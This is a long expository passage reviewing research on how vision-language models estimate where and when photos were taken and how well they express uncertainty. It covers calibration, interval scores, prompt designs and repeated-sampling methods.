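An answer that is right with probability p has an expected utility of p × G − (1 − p), where G is the utility of a correct answer. If a model is certain of the year and has a particular day in mind, answering with the year has a utility of 0.54. Naming the day has an expected utility of 2p − 1, which exceeds 0.54 only if the day is more than about 77% likely to be right. Naming the month is better than naming the year only if the month is more than about 89% likely to be right, because a correct month earns less than a correct day but the penalty for a wrong answer is the same.

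These thresholds depend on the penalty for errors. If a wrong answer scored 0, naming the day would be the better choice above 54% confidence. If it scored −4, which might suit someone about to publish a location, the threshold would rise to 91%.

Ellinger and Groh tested the trained models on people they had left out of training. They compared these models with the untuned models, with response aggregation, and with a method that shortens every overly specific answer to the best fixed level, such as the year. They chose that level for each model using the test results, which gives this method an unfair advantage. The table shows utility multiplied by 100.

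| Model and question | Untuned | Best fixed level | Response aggregation | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5 1.2B, dates | −73.5 | 3.4 | −35.8 | 3.5 |
| Ministral 3 3B, dates | −23.8 | 15.0 | −32.6 | 29.6 |
| Qwen3.5 9B, dates | 20.0 | 29.3 | 36.1 | 37.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B, dates | −2.6 | 29.9 | 20.0 | 15.5 |
| LFM2.5 1.2B, places | −34.1 | −7.8 | −34.7 | 9.5 |
| Ministral 3 3B, places | −12.0 | −4.0 | 16.6 | 4.8 |
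| Qwen3.5 9B, places | −19.3 | −7.8 | 18.0 | 12.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B, places | 19.2 | 19.2 | 19.7 | 16.5 |

Fine-tuning beat the untuned model in seven of the eight rows, and in all seven the 95% confidence interval for the gain lies above zero. The evidence that it beats the simple rule of always answering at the best fixed level is weaker. It scored higher than that rule in six rows, but only three of those gains have intervals above zero (Ministral on dates, and LFM and Qwen on places). On dates, Gemma did clearly worse than it would have by always giving the year.

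Much of the improvement comes from removing details that the models got wrong. Cutting Ministral's dates to just the year raised its accuracy from 38% to 75%, because many of its answers had the right year but the wrong day.

The gains also depend on penalizing wrong answers. When a wrong answer scored 0, fine-tuning lowered the place scores for all four models. The place scores are also less reliable because software had to match every place name to a database. A person who checked 25 answers judged that the software had processed 21 of them correctly.

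On other questions, such as who wrote a book, fine-tuning raised accuracy for all four models but made Gemma less likely to say it didn't know. A judge model rated Gemma's original answer better in 1,103 cases, and in 916 of them the tuned version gave a wrong answer where the original had abstained. Ellinger and Groh suspect the cause is the 16-of-20 rule, which trains a model to answer even when a few of its samples disagree. "I don't know" was also rare in Gemma's training, making up 105 of its 4,339 targets about people, compared with 748 of 3,418 for LFM.

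The main limitation for geolocation is that these questions test facts recalled from text and didn't require any model to look at a photo. A visual mistake can be just as consistent as a false memory, so a model that mistook the Noordwijk Ferris wheel for Scheveningen's in 16 of 20 attempts would learn to answer "Scheveningen".

Places near a border cause another problem. If half of a model's answers are Porto and the other half are Vigo, about 120 km away in Spain, the most specific level they share is the continent. An area drawn on a map could include both cities without covering the rest of Europe.

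### Evasive answers and nested answers

A model can avoid being wrong by answering vaguely. Yona and colleagues treat "Earth" as a trivial answer to where someone was born, since anyone could give it without knowing who the person was. Ellinger and Groh compared their models' answers with equally empty replies, such as that a book "was written by an author". They ranked any correct answer above a wrong one, and the more specific of two correct answers above the other. The empty replies beat every model, before and after training, because they were never wrong. Even the tuned Qwen model won only 33% of these comparisons and lost 48%.

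Utility is harder to exploit. "Europe" scores at most 0.18, and it scores higher than giving no answer only if it is right more than about 85% of the time. But a fixed scale can't account for what each reader needs. "Northern Portugal" may be enough for someone sorting holiday photos but useless to an investigator who has to find a building. The investigator also loses a lead when a model withholds its best guess. In Zhang and Wang's study, some of the models that named no building may have had a candidate worth checking.

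A nested answer can include a specific guess and label it as a guess, as in "Portugal, almost certainly; probably the north; Porto is a guess." Suppose the model's probabilities are 98% for the country, 80% for the region and 45% for the city. On Ellinger and Groh's scale, the expected utilities are 0.47, 0.44 and −0.10. A model that could give only one answer should say "Portugal", but then the reader wouldn't learn that the model has a region with an 80% chance of being right and a promising city. The nested answer gives all three levels with a separate hedge for each, so the reader can see which parts are in doubt.

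The GeoGuessr experts in Talreja and colleagues' study expressed their doubts in much the same way. A nested answer is also harder to call evasive, because it names a city that can turn out to be wrong.

A model that gives nested answers may call the country nearly certain, the region likely and the town a guess for every photo, whether it shows a street full of signs or an empty forest road. The hedges then don't show which photos are harder to place. A tester can check for this by comparing accuracy at each level across photos with different wording. Ellinger and Groh suggest combining hedges with different levels of specificity but leave it to future work. Liu and Cohan's results are a reason for caution, because the models they tested barely distinguished one hedge from another. Separate percentages for the country, region and town would be easier to check than hedges.

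## Estimating when a photo was taken

A model can express doubt about a year more simply than doubt about a location. A range of years such as 1965–1990 needs only two numbers, and a reader can check whether the true year falls between them. A range of locations needs a region on a map, which has a shape as well as a size and may need two separate parts if the evidence is split between, for example, Porto and Vigo.

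### Clues to the year

The best clues to a photo's year are things that manufacturers redesign often. *A Matter of Time* (Tekaya, Waldner and Zeppelzauer, 2025) collected 10,091 images of objects and the year each object first appeared. It tested 37 models that score how well an image matches a piece of text, rather than writing replies. Each model compared every image with a sentence such as "Was built in the year 1965" for every year from 1700 to 2024, and the best match counted as its answer. One of the best models had a mean error of about 2.6 years for cars and mobile phones, 18 years for ships and 33 years for musical instruments. Phones are easier partly because they only go back to 1984 in this collection, but the cars go back to 1888.

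A car's model gives only the earliest possible date for the photo. A 1965 model could appear in a photo taken in 1966 or at a vintage rally in 2020, so the estimated range should often extend further after the best guess than before it. *Blind Dates* (Barancová, Wevers and van Noord, 2023) found that dating errors for historical photos were smaller when a photo contained a car or bus and larger when it contained a bicycle, boat or train.

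Clothes and hairstyles also change over time. *IMAGO* (2020), a study of family albums, describes a system trained on high-school yearbook portraits from 1950 to 2014. The system named the exact year for 41.6% of portraits and came within five years for 75.8%. If the birth year of someone in the photo is known, the method in *Photo Dating by Facial Age Aggregation* (2025) adds the person's apparent age to that year. For example, if someone born in 1940 looks about 35, the estimated date is around 1975. Any error in the age becomes an error in the date.

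Film can also help date a photo, because colour processes changed over the decades. *Date Estimation in the Wild of Scanned Historical Photos* (2021) cites an earlier system that used those changes to date colour photos.

Photos of the night sky allow a much more exact method. Stars move very slowly relative to one another, and the program in *Blind Date* (2008) uses their positions to work out the year. Its median error was about one year on good scientific images. It also gives an uncertainty range. For all the web images its developers tried, this range contained the recorded date, although they warn that many of those dates were unreliable. The program can calculate the range from the known motion of the stars, but a chatbot has no such formula for estimating a date from haircuts.

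### Season and time of day

Estimating the season or the time of day is a different task from estimating the year. Leaves and snow show the season, and shadows can show the hour, but none of them shows the year. A model's confidence about one of these estimates is therefore weak evidence about the others. *GT-Loc* (Shatwell and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that estimates both time and place from a photo, and it reports separate results for time of year and time of day.

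Estimates of the month and hour depend on where the photo was taken. July is summer in Spain and winter in Argentina. According to *GTPred* (2026), early methods for finding the time from the sun's position needed a visible sky, known coordinates and outside databases. *Learning Geo-Temporal Image Features* (2019) found that location helped its system estimate the hour but not the month. The paper suggests this may be because most of its photos came from the northern hemisphere, where the seasons fall in the same months.

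Hours and months are cyclical, so 23:30 and 00:30 are only an hour apart. A range can cross midnight, but a low sun may fit both 7 a.m. and 7 p.m. and no time between them. A single range covering both would have to include the whole day or the whole night. In an example from Wasi and colleagues, a model placed a scene from Uruguay in neighbouring Argentina but got the time wrong by about 11 hours because it confused sunrise with sunset.

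In a test by Wasi and colleagues, earth scientists came within an hour of the true time for 57.9% of photos, compared with 33.74% for the best model. The researchers conclude that models are well behind experts on every question about time, but OpenAI's o4-mini named the right month slightly more often than the experts did (48.2% of photos, compared with 46.1%). The test didn't ask for the year.

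### Errors and confidence about the year

In *Seeing Time*, Zhou, Qing and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to estimate the year each of 1,028 news photos was taken. The photos came from Wikimedia Commons, dated from 1952 to 2025, and showed sports, politics, electronics, disasters and other subjects. The mean error, averaged over the ten models, was 4.17 years. Answering 2012, the median year, for every photo would have given a mean error of 9.85 years, and answering the mean or most common year would have given a slightly larger error.

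Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most accurate, with a mean error of 1.91 years. It gave the exact year for 55.6% of photos. InternVL3.5 8B, a small open model, had a mean error of 12.43 years, worse than always answering "2012". The nine models other than InternVL3.5 8B had an average error of about 3.3 years.

These photos were easier to date than a random selection would be. Zhou and colleagues started with 2,077 photos and discarded about half, including those with a visible year and those with too few clues. One rejected photo shows a favela that had looked much the same for decades. The right answer for that photo is a very wide range of dates, and the test can't measure whether a model would give one.

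Many of the remaining photos show well-known events, such as World Cup matches, so a model could recognize the event without using any of the clues above. *Beyond Memorization* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.0 dated popular buildings much more accurately than obscure ones, although some other models were less accurate on the popular ones.

Zhou and colleagues also had one model, Qwen3-8B, give a confidence from 0 to 100 with each year it estimated. Its confidence was never below 60. The table leaves out the two photos with confidence in the 60s, and both of those estimates were more than three years off.

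| Stated confidence | Photos | Exact year | Within 1 year | Within 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70–79 | 140 | 17.1% | 29.3% | 51.4% |
| 80–89 | 251 | 24.7% | 40.2% | 62.9% |
| 90–94 | 281 | 32.7% | 48.4% | 68.9% |
| 95–99 | 354 | 58.2% | 70.3% | 81.9% |

The model's confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones well enough to be useful. Its most confident answers gave the exact year more than three times as often as answers with 70–79% confidence. The AUROC for the exact year, calculated from these groups, is about 68%, compared with 62% for the invented model in the earlier example.

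But the model was also badly overconfident about the exact year. Its confidence averaged 88%, and it named the exact year for only 37% of photos, a gap of 51 points. If answers within one year count as correct, its accuracy rises to 51% and the gap falls to 37 points. If answers within three years count, its accuracy is 69% and the gap is 19 points. The model's answers and confidence scores are the same in all three cases, and only the definition of a correct answer changes. With a ten-year window, the model might even be underconfident.

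It is most natural to score the model's confidence against the exact year, because the model named a single year. But a reader who sees "1987, confidence 95" could easily take it to mean "the late 1980s, almost certainly". Even under the three-year definition, the model was overconfident in every row of the table, though the gap for the top group could be as small as 13 points.

### Black-and-white photos

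Zhou and colleagues also tested whether models treat black-and-white photos as old. They showed each model 1,200 pairs of colour photos and asked which photo in each pair was taken earlier, then repeated the question with one photo converted to greyscale.

The ten models picked the earlier photo 70.9% of the time when both were in colour. Accuracy rose to 84.5% when only the older photo was grey, and fell to 47.3%, slightly below chance, when only the newer one was grey. That last condition misled InternVL3.5 8B, which was right 24.9% of the time, much more than Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was right 78.8% of the time.

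Guessing that a grey photo is old is reasonable unless it shows something recent. The effect was smallest for photos of electronics, where the devices themselves help date the picture. The test didn't record confidence scores, so it can't show whether the models were also overconfident about the grey photos.

Zhou and colleagues tried to correct the bias by telling five open models to consider whether they would give the same answer if the colours were swapped. The difference in accuracy between the two grey conditions fell from 48.5 to 27.5 points, which they describe as a significant improvement in robustness. Only about half of that reduction came from better answers. Accuracy rose by about 10 points when the newer photo was grey but fell by about 11 points when the older one was, so the models relied less on colour without getting more pairs right overall.

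Colour can also mislead in the other direction. In *Blind Dates*, a model dated a 1999 press photo to 1952, but got the date right after Barancová and colleagues colourized the photo. The same model dated a 1952 photo to 1999, then changed its answer to 1954 when that photo was colourized. They chose these two photos because colourizing improved the model's estimates most for them, so neither is typical.

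### Scoring a range of years

The answer "1826 to today" is always right, but it is as useless for a date as "on Earth" is for a location. The interval score, often called the Winkler score, therefore takes both misses and width into account:

interval score = (U − L) + (2/α) × (years by which the truth falls outside the range)

L and U are the first and last years of the range, and α is the share of cases in which the true year may fall outside it. For an 80% range, α is 0.2, and each year between the true year and the nearest end of the range adds 10 points to the score if the range misses. Lower scores are better.

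Suppose a photo is from 1984. An 80% range of 1975–1980 is five years wide and misses by four years, so it scores 5 + 10 × 4 = 45. A range of 1965–1990 is 25 years wide and contains the true date, so it scores 25. The narrow range would do better for a photo from 1978, scoring 5 to the wide range's 25, and the two would tie for a photo from 1982, which the narrow range misses by two years.

The interval score is proper, like the Brier score. *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) includes a short proof. For example, moving the end of the range from 1980 to 1981 adds one point for width but takes 10 points off the penalty if the photo is from after 1980. If there is a 15% chance of that, the expected saving is about 1.5 points, so the extra year is worth adding. If the chance is only 5%, the expected saving is about 0.5 points and the extra year isn't worth adding.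 The best place to end the range is where the chance of a later date is 10%, or α/2 in general. The same is true at the start of the range, which leaves an 80% chance that the date falls inside it.

A single year counts as a range with no width, so its score is ten times its error. In the main test in *Seeing Time*, Qwen3-8B had a mean error of 3.34 years, which gives an average score of about 33. Without any new information about the photos, the model could improve this to roughly 24 by adding three years on each side of every answer, even though the extra width adds six points. This assumes that its errors were distributed as in the confidence test.

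### Dating artworks with a range

Schneider and Bell (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Art-Historical Dating with Vision–Language Models*, built a system that gives both a year and an 80% range. They took 6,000 paintings, prints, drawings and sculptures from Wikidata, an open database, with equal numbers from each half-century between 1401 and 2000. The system isn't a chatbot. It works in three steps:

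1. An existing image model, such as CLIP, turns the picture of the artwork into a list of numbers.
2. Three separate regressions use those numbers to estimate the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of the possible creation years. The middle one is the system's single best year, and the other two are the ends of its range.
3. The system widens every range, using its errors on 600 artworks that it didn't train on. This is a form of conformal prediction, a general method for giving ranges a chosen coverage.

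The regressions learn different percentiles because they have different penalties for error. For the 90th percentile, the penalty for guessing a year too early is nine times the penalty for guessing a year too late, so the regression is trained to predict a year later than the true one about 90% of the time.

Schneider and Bell tested the system on another 600 artworks. The first row of the table is a baseline that ignores the picture and gives every artwork the same range.

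| Method | Coverage of 80% range | Mean width | Mean error of single year | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same range for every artwork | 82.5% | 448 years | 144 years | 514 |
| CLIP, before widening | 63.7% | 178 years | 66 years | 330 |
| CLIP, after widening | 80.5% | 235 years | 66 years | 309 |
| SigLIP2, before widening | 58.0% | 184 years | 66 years | 341 |
| SigLIP2, after widening | 82.0% | 251 years | 68 years | 320 |

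The system had learned to produce ranges directly, but they were too narrow before the last step. Widening them by about a third brought coverage close to 80% and improved the interval score. The baseline also has good coverage, but its ranges are nearly twice as wide. A range of 235 years is still too wide for most art historians, but it accurately reflects how much the system can tell from the picture.

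The 80% is an average over all the artworks, and the rate varies widely between groups. With SigLIP2, the widened ranges contained the date of 95.4% of works from the 18th century but only 60.0% of works from the 15th. The system tends to date works too close to the middle of the period, placing 15th-century works 87 years too late on average and 20th-century works 69 years too early. The ranges also contained the date less often for sculptures (73.3%) than for drawings (87.3%). The 80% is therefore not a reliable guide for an object known to be, for example, a medieval sculpture.

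Some errors occur when an object's style is older than the object itself. The system gave far too early a date for a 1961 drawing of a pulpit, which uses religious ornament from a much earlier period. A photo of actors in period costume could cause the same mistake.

### Chatbots' ranges for other numbers

Neither *Seeing Time* nor the artwork study asked a chatbot for a range of years. The closest evidence comes from text questions with numerical answers. Epstein and colleagues' test, FermiEval, uses rough estimation problems from a school science competition, such as how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania. Each answer is a power of ten (10¹³ for the pennies), and the model gives a range between two powers of ten at a stated level of confidence.

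The main results are for three small commercial models: GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and a version of Grok. Their 99% ranges contained the true answer only 65% of the time on average. Three open models were also overconfident. Asking for more certainty barely helped, as the results for GPT-4o mini show.

| Coverage requested | Coverage of stated range | Coverage of range from token probabilities | Coverage predicted by a 65% "tunnel" |
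|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 85% | 58.5% |
| 95% | 59% | 89% | 62% |
| 99% | 64% | 90% | 64% |

For the third column, Epstein and colleagues didn't use the model's written range. They had it answer with a single whole number and built a range from the numbers it gave the highest probabilities. These ranges had much better coverage, so the model's probabilities reflected uncertainty that its written ranges left out. At the 90% level, however, they had a worse interval score than the written ones, 33.3 against 27.9.

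Epstein and colleagues explain the narrow ranges with what they call a perception tunnel. They assume that a model has a full distribution of possible answers but uses only one slice of it each time it answers, and treats that slice as the whole distribution. For a photo, the full distribution might run from 1950 to 2000, but the model might use only 1955–1985 on one attempt and 1965–1995 on the next. The range it gives each time fits only the slice it used.

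If the slice contains a share β of the full distribution, a range meant to cover 90% covers only 90% of β. Asking for 99% instead of 90% can raise coverage only slightly, and never above β. With β set to 65%, this predicts the last column of the table, which is close to GPT-4o mini's results. The fit is weak evidence, though, because β was chosen to match the results and the calculation assumes that the full distribution is calibrated. A model that gives ranges of similar width whatever confidence level is requested would produce the same flat pattern. Epstein and colleagues present the tunnel as a hypothesis.

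Their correction doesn't depend on the explanation. They measured how far the true answers fell outside the model's ranges on 500 practice questions, then used those misses to choose a fixed amount by which to extend both ends of every new range. On 500 other questions, coverage came close to the requested level for all three commercial models. At the 99% level, the average interval score fell from 293 to 119.

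Newer models are also overconfident on other kinds of questions. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, for statistics on health, personality and jobs. The models' 95% ranges contained the true value only 9% to 44% of the time. Coverage was 42.6% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.5% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. More reasoning made the ranges wider relative to the estimates but didn't significantly improve coverage.

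The percentages from these studies shouldn't be applied to photos. An estimate of how many pennies cover a state can be wrong by a factor of a thousand, but a photo can't be older than photography or newer than today. Photos also add a source of error that the text questions don't have, because a model can miss visual clues. Still, the models probably fail in the same way on photos, since both tasks require them to express uncertainty as two numbers. A chatbot's "95% range" of years should be treated as too narrow until someone has tested it on photos with known dates.

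The correction can also be applied to date ranges, but the method matters. Adding the same number of years to every range would widen the range for a photo of a new phone as much as the range for a photo of a forest. Hobor and colleagues instead widened each range in proportion to its original width, which keeps narrow ranges fairly narrow. This works well only if the model gives wider ranges for photos that are harder to date. With either method, cutting off any part of the range that extends past today's date doesn't reduce coverage.

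## Asking a model for its uncertainty

Correcting a model's ranges from its past errors requires a set of photos with known answers. Someone with one photo and a chatbot doesn't have such a set, but they can still choose how to ask for the model's confidence and how many times to ask.

### Four ways to ask

| Request | Possible reply | What a tester could check |
|---|---|---|
| A score from 0 to 100 | "Porto, 80" | Nothing, until someone defines a right answer |
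| The probability of a named event | "80% that it is within 25 km of this point" | Whether such claims are true 80% of the time |
| Probabilities for several places | "Porto 60%, Vigo 25%, elsewhere 15%" | The same, for each place and for "elsewhere" |
| A radius for a fixed probability | "80% within 40 km of this point" | Whether 80% of such circles contain the true location |

The most common request is for a score alone. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) uses a careful version. After the model has answered, a separate message asks for a whole number based on how likely the answer is to be correct, where 0 means almost no chance, 70 means "moderately confident" and 100 means total certainty. This works for a multiple-choice question, but it doesn't define what "correct" means for a photo. "Moderately confident" also only loosely describes being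 right seven times in ten.

Models also use very few of the available confidence scores. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, tested six language models on text questions and found that the three most common scores made up 78–92% of each model's replies. For a given level of accuracy, confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better on a scale from 0 to 20 than on one from 0 to 100. The models still preferred round numbers when the scale had odd limits.

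The wording of the request can also affect the confidence a model states. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) tested seven versions of the request, some with a different scale and others with "probability" or "certainty" in place of "confidence". Stated confidence was less stable across these versions (0.913, where higher is more stable) than across rewordings of the question itself (0.986). Confidence scores from different prompts may therefore not be comparable.

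A model's stated confidence can be inaccurate even when the question defines exactly what event it refers to. The claims in Zhang and Wang's confirmation task specified a place and a limit of 150 metres, yet the models were highly confident in most of the false claims they accepted.

A list of candidates shows the reader where the remaining probability lies. It also makes the model weigh the candidates against each other, because their probabilities have to add up to 100%. This may matter a good deal. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) gave text models an answer and asked only for the probability that it was right. The models' confidence barely separated correct answers from plausible wrong ones. A chatbot asked about Porto in one message and Vigo in another could therefore easily call both likely.

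The radius is the hardest of the four to trust. The most similar format that has been tested is the numerical range, and Epstein and colleagues found that the ranges were much too narrow.

### Describing the photo first

*Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* measured how overconfident models are on visual questions and tested a two-message method for reducing that overconfidence. In the first message, the model describes the image in detail and gives a confidence figure for what it saw. In the second, it does the task and gives a confidence figure for its answer, taking the first figure into account.

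The researchers compared this with three alternatives on two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL. The standard prompt requests reasoning, an answer and a confidence in one message. In the "several candidates" method, the model lists possible answers with a confidence for each, and the one with the highest confidence counts as its answer. In the "ask afterwards" method, a second message requests the confidence. Each cell shows accuracy and then ECE in points.

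| Method | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | Qwen2.5-VL 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Standard prompt | 47.7% / 46.7 | 53.7% / 43.1 |
| Several candidates | 49.6% / 46.2 | 51.1% / 44.7 |
| Ask afterwards | 47.7% / 43.6 | 52.3% / 40.2 |
| Describe first | 49.2% / 42.4 | 57.0% / 36.5 |

Describing the photo first gave the lowest ECE for both models, but the gains are smaller than they look. If the larger model was overconfident at every level, its average confidence fell only from 96.8% to 93.5%, which accounts for half of the 6.6-point improvement in ECE. The other half came from getting more answers right. The model was still badly overconfident, since only 57% of its answers were correct.

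The tasks were also very different from geolocation. They covered graphs of functions, chess positions, science questions and network diagrams. On the games, the "ask afterwards" method had a lower ECE than describing first.

*The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* gives a reason to expect only modest gains from asking. The researchers edited Qwen3-VL 4B's written answers to maths problems, replacing the description of the image with a substantially different one and leaving the reasoning and final answer unchanged. In about 40% of comparisons, the model's confidence hardly changed. Hiding part of the text lowered confidence slightly, but hiding all of it pushed confidence back up. When the model wrote something like "wait" or "let me recheck", its confidence moved by two points or less in 78.5% of cases.

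These experiments didn't use the two-message method, which tells the model to consider its earlier confidence. That instruction may help, but when a model writes a careful description and then gives a percentage, the percentage may not depend on the description.

### A prompt for places and a prompt for dates

A typical benchmark prompt, such as the one Jay and colleagues used, has the model play a GeoGuessr competitor, explain its reasoning and give a country, a city and coordinates. It leaves no room for a second candidate or for doubt. A better prompt for someone who needs to act on the answer would be:

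> Where was this photo taken? First list the clues you can see, without naming any place. Then list up to five candidate locations, each more than 50 km from the others. For each one, give coordinates and the probability that the photo was taken within 25 km of them. Add the probability that it was taken somewhere else, so the total is 100%. For your first candidate, also give the probability that the country is right. If the clues don't support any specific location, say so and name the smallest area they do support.

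Researchers have tested similar versions of two of these parts on other visual tasks. Asking the model to describe the image first, in a separate message, helped somewhat. Asking for several candidates barely improved the ECE, but that test discarded all but the top candidate, and an investigator would want to check the others. Zhang and Wang used photos to test the permission to name no location, and the models they tested often declined to name a building when the prompt allowed it.

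The rest of the prompt is supported only by reasoning, and the complete prompt is untested. The 25 km limit gives the percentages a meaning, and the 50 km rule keeps the circles from overlapping, so no spot counts twice. The "somewhere else" option matters because a model that must divide 100% among its own candidates can't express the chance that all of them are wrong.

For dates, a range needs only three numbers:

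> In what year was this photo taken? List the clues first, with the earliest and latest year that each one allows. An object may be much older than the photo. Then give your best single year, a year with a 10% chance that the photo is older, and a year with a 10% chance that it is newer.

The last two years requested form an 80% range, and using them as its endpoints gives the best expected interval score. Hobor and colleagues asked for answers to health and jobs questions in a similar format, a value with a lower and an upper limit. Some models replied without three usable numbers, mostly to request more information, which Hobor and colleagues consider an appropriate way to abstain. The format is easy to score, but the ranges in their tests were far too narrow, and nothing suggests that asking for two separate 10% chances would fix that. The instruction to date each clue and the warning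 about old objects are also untested.

### Kelsey Piper's GeoGuessr prompt

The best-known prompt for this task comes from the journalist Kelsey Piper. In April 2025 she reported that o3 had identified a Californian beach from a photo of sand, sky and a kite. She had built up the prompt by asking the model after each mistake how it could have avoided it, then adding its answer to the prompt.

Scott Alexander's *Testing AI's GeoGuessr Genius*, on Astral Codex Ten, includes the full text of a prompt that deals largely with uncertainty. The model must list raw observations before interpreting them, then name exactly five candidates, with the first and fifth at least 160 km apart, and rate each from 1 to 5. It must also pick a rival to its favourite and say what would rule the favourite out. Finally, it gives a location with its "residual uncertainty (km radius)", which it must widen if all the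 clues are weak. The prompt doesn't attach a probability to the radius, so nobody can say how often it should contain the true location.

Alexander tried the prompt on one Street View scene and several of his own unpublished photos. o3 correctly placed a picture of rocks and a homemade flag in the Himalayas near Gorak Shep, Nepal, give or take 8 km. For his old house in Westland, Michigan, it chose a street in Richfield, Minnesota, with about 40% on being within 15 km and 70% on the surrounding metropolitan area. Its alternatives included the correct state, with 20% on Wisconsin and about 10% on Michigan or Ontario. For a close-up of brown water, o3 favoured the Ganges and put the Mekong, the correct answer, at about 10%.

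These replies are far more useful than a bare pin, but half a dozen photos are too few to show whether o3 was calibrated.

Alexander relayed Piper's view that the prompt significantly improved o3's performance. Nobody seems to have measured this until 2026, when Goedecke ran o3 on 200 photos with Piper's prompt and with a basic one (*The famous o3 "GeoGuessr" prompt did not work*).

| Prompt | Median error | Within 25 km | Within 100 km |
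|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 83.2 km | 58 of 200 | 109 of 200 |
| Piper's | 102.3 km | 59 of 200 | 99 of 200 |

The long prompt gave no visible benefit. Whether it did harm is less clear, since the two were level at 25 km and Goedecke published no margins of error. He attributes the prompt's reputation to the model's underlying skill. A model already good at a task will still look good under an elaborate prompt, and its replies will readily describe the latest addition as helpful. But he scored only the final locations, so the parts of the prompt that deal with uncertainty, the candidate list and the radius, remain untested.

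### Asking 20 times

A user can also judge a model's confidence by asking the same question several times and comparing the answers, as Yona and colleagues did with factual questions. Each request should go in a new chat so that earlier answers can't influence later ones.

Suppose a model locates the same street scene 20 times, with one pair of coordinates each time. Twelve answers fall near Porto, five in Galicia around Vigo, and three in southern Brazil around Florianópolis. The answers can be grouped by distance:

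1. Find the answer with the most other answers within 25 km. Together they form the first group.
2. Set that group aside and repeat the step with the remaining answers.
3. Report the centre of each group and its share of the total.

| Group | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Porto | 12 | 60% |
| Vigo | 5 | 25% |
| Florianópolis | 3 | 15% |

Averaging the coordinates instead would be a mistake. With Porto at 41.15° N, 8.61° W, Vigo at 42.24° N, 8.72° W and Florianópolis at 27.60° S, 48.55° W, the averages are

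latitude = (12 × 41.15 + 5 × 42.24 − 3 × 27.60) / 20 ≈ 31.1° N

longitude = (12 × 8.61 + 5 × 8.72 + 3 × 48.55) / 20 ≈ 14.6° W

This point is in the Atlantic between Madeira and Morocco, about 1,240 km from Porto. The three Brazilian answers out of 20 were enough to move the average there. Leaving them out makes the error harder to notice, because the average of the other 17 is a believable spot on land about 35 km north of Porto, even though none of the 20 answers was there.

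Each group's share of the answers depends on the distance chosen for grouping. Vigo is about 120 km from Porto, so with a limit of 200 km the two groups merge and contain 85% of the answers. A user could report both figures, 60% for the Porto area and 85% for north-western Iberia. A radius can mislead here because a circle around Porto must extend about 120 km to include 80% of the answers, but about 8,700 km to include 90%.

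*Image-based Geo-localization for Robotics* (2025) measures agreement as the share of all pairs of answers that lie within a set distance of each other. It applies this to answers about the same place by day and by night, or to reworded prompts, but the measure also works when the same question is repeated. Twenty answers make 190 pairs. If every group above is less than 25 km across, 66 pairs agree on Porto, 10 on Vigo and 3 on Florianópolis, so 79 of the 190 pairs agree, or 42%. This figure helps decide which of many photos to check first, but it doesn't show where the rival locations are.

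Twenty answers give only a rough estimate of how often the model names each place. The 60% for Porto has a standard error of about 11 points, and a place that the model names 5% of the time has a 36% chance of not appearing in the twenty answers.

For dates, Epstein and colleagues propose asking the model for an 80% range many times, then taking the 10th percentile of the starting years and the 90th percentile of the ending years. With 20 replies, these are roughly the second-earliest start and the second-latest end. The researchers prove that, with enough repetitions, this method recovers the correct range if their perception-tunnel hypothesis is right. If a model gives nearly the same narrow range every time, combining the ranges won't widen it.

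### The same mistake every time

Repeated sampling can't reveal a mistake that a model makes every time, such as always placing the Noordwijk photo in Scheveningen.

In *Calibrating Uncertainty Quantification of Multi-Modal LLMs using Grounding*, Padhi, Kaur and colleagues (2025) found that a small medical model gave consistently wrong answers in 25 of the 75 cases they checked by hand. In one case, it kept naming the lung and spinal cord in a brain scan. Their solution is to have a second model check whether the image supports the answer, but this requires examples with known answers to set the strength of the correction.

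The formula used to turn agreement into a percentage also matters. Padhi and colleagues tried four common formulas on the medical images, and the ECE ranged from 3 to 43 points before any correction. The 60% for Porto therefore measures agreement, and only a test on photos with known locations could show whether it is also a fair probability.

A user who suspects that one feature is misleading the model can cover that feature and ask again. With the Ferris wheel hidden, the model would have to rely on the dunes and the hotel. Zhou and colleagues covered landmarks to measure their influence, but they didn't test whether users could check an answer this way.

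### Which signals predict errors best

Seifi, Dorovatas and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal LLMs*, compared these approaches on twelve open models from the InternVL and Qwen families. The questions came from general visual benchmarks, with answers ranging from a single letter to several sentences. Besides stated confidence, they tested four other kinds of signal:

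- **Abstention.** The model may answer "UNKNOWN".
- **Self-check.** The model sees its own answer and chooses "true" or "false". The researchers use the probability it gives to "true", not anything it writes.
- **Token uncertainty.** The researchers look at how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, and take the most uncertain point in the answer. This works much better if the model generates a second answer with more randomness.
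- **Agreement.** The model answers ten more times, and another model compares the meanings.

The table shows how well each signal separated right answers from wrong ones, measured by AUROC. It also shows how many times the model has to run for each question, including the original answer.

| Signal | Cost | Short answers | One sentence | Long answers | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1 | 58% | 62% | 61% | 60% |
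| Abstention | 1 | 61% | 67% | 54% | 60% |
| Self-check | 2 | 69% | 72% | 72% | 71% |
| Token uncertainty | 2 | 75% | 64% | 57% | 67% |
| Agreement (best version) | 11 | 76% | 68% | 74% | 74% |
| Combination | 3 | 81% | 79% | 74% | 79% |

Agreement was the best single signal overall, but token uncertainty nearly matched it on short answers with less than a fifth of the compute. The combination uses token uncertainty for answers of up to five words and the self-check for longer ones, and it flags any question on which the model abstains. On average, it beat each signal used alone. However, Seifi and colleagues used a small set of questions with known answers to put its parts on a common scale, so someone with only one photo can't use it.

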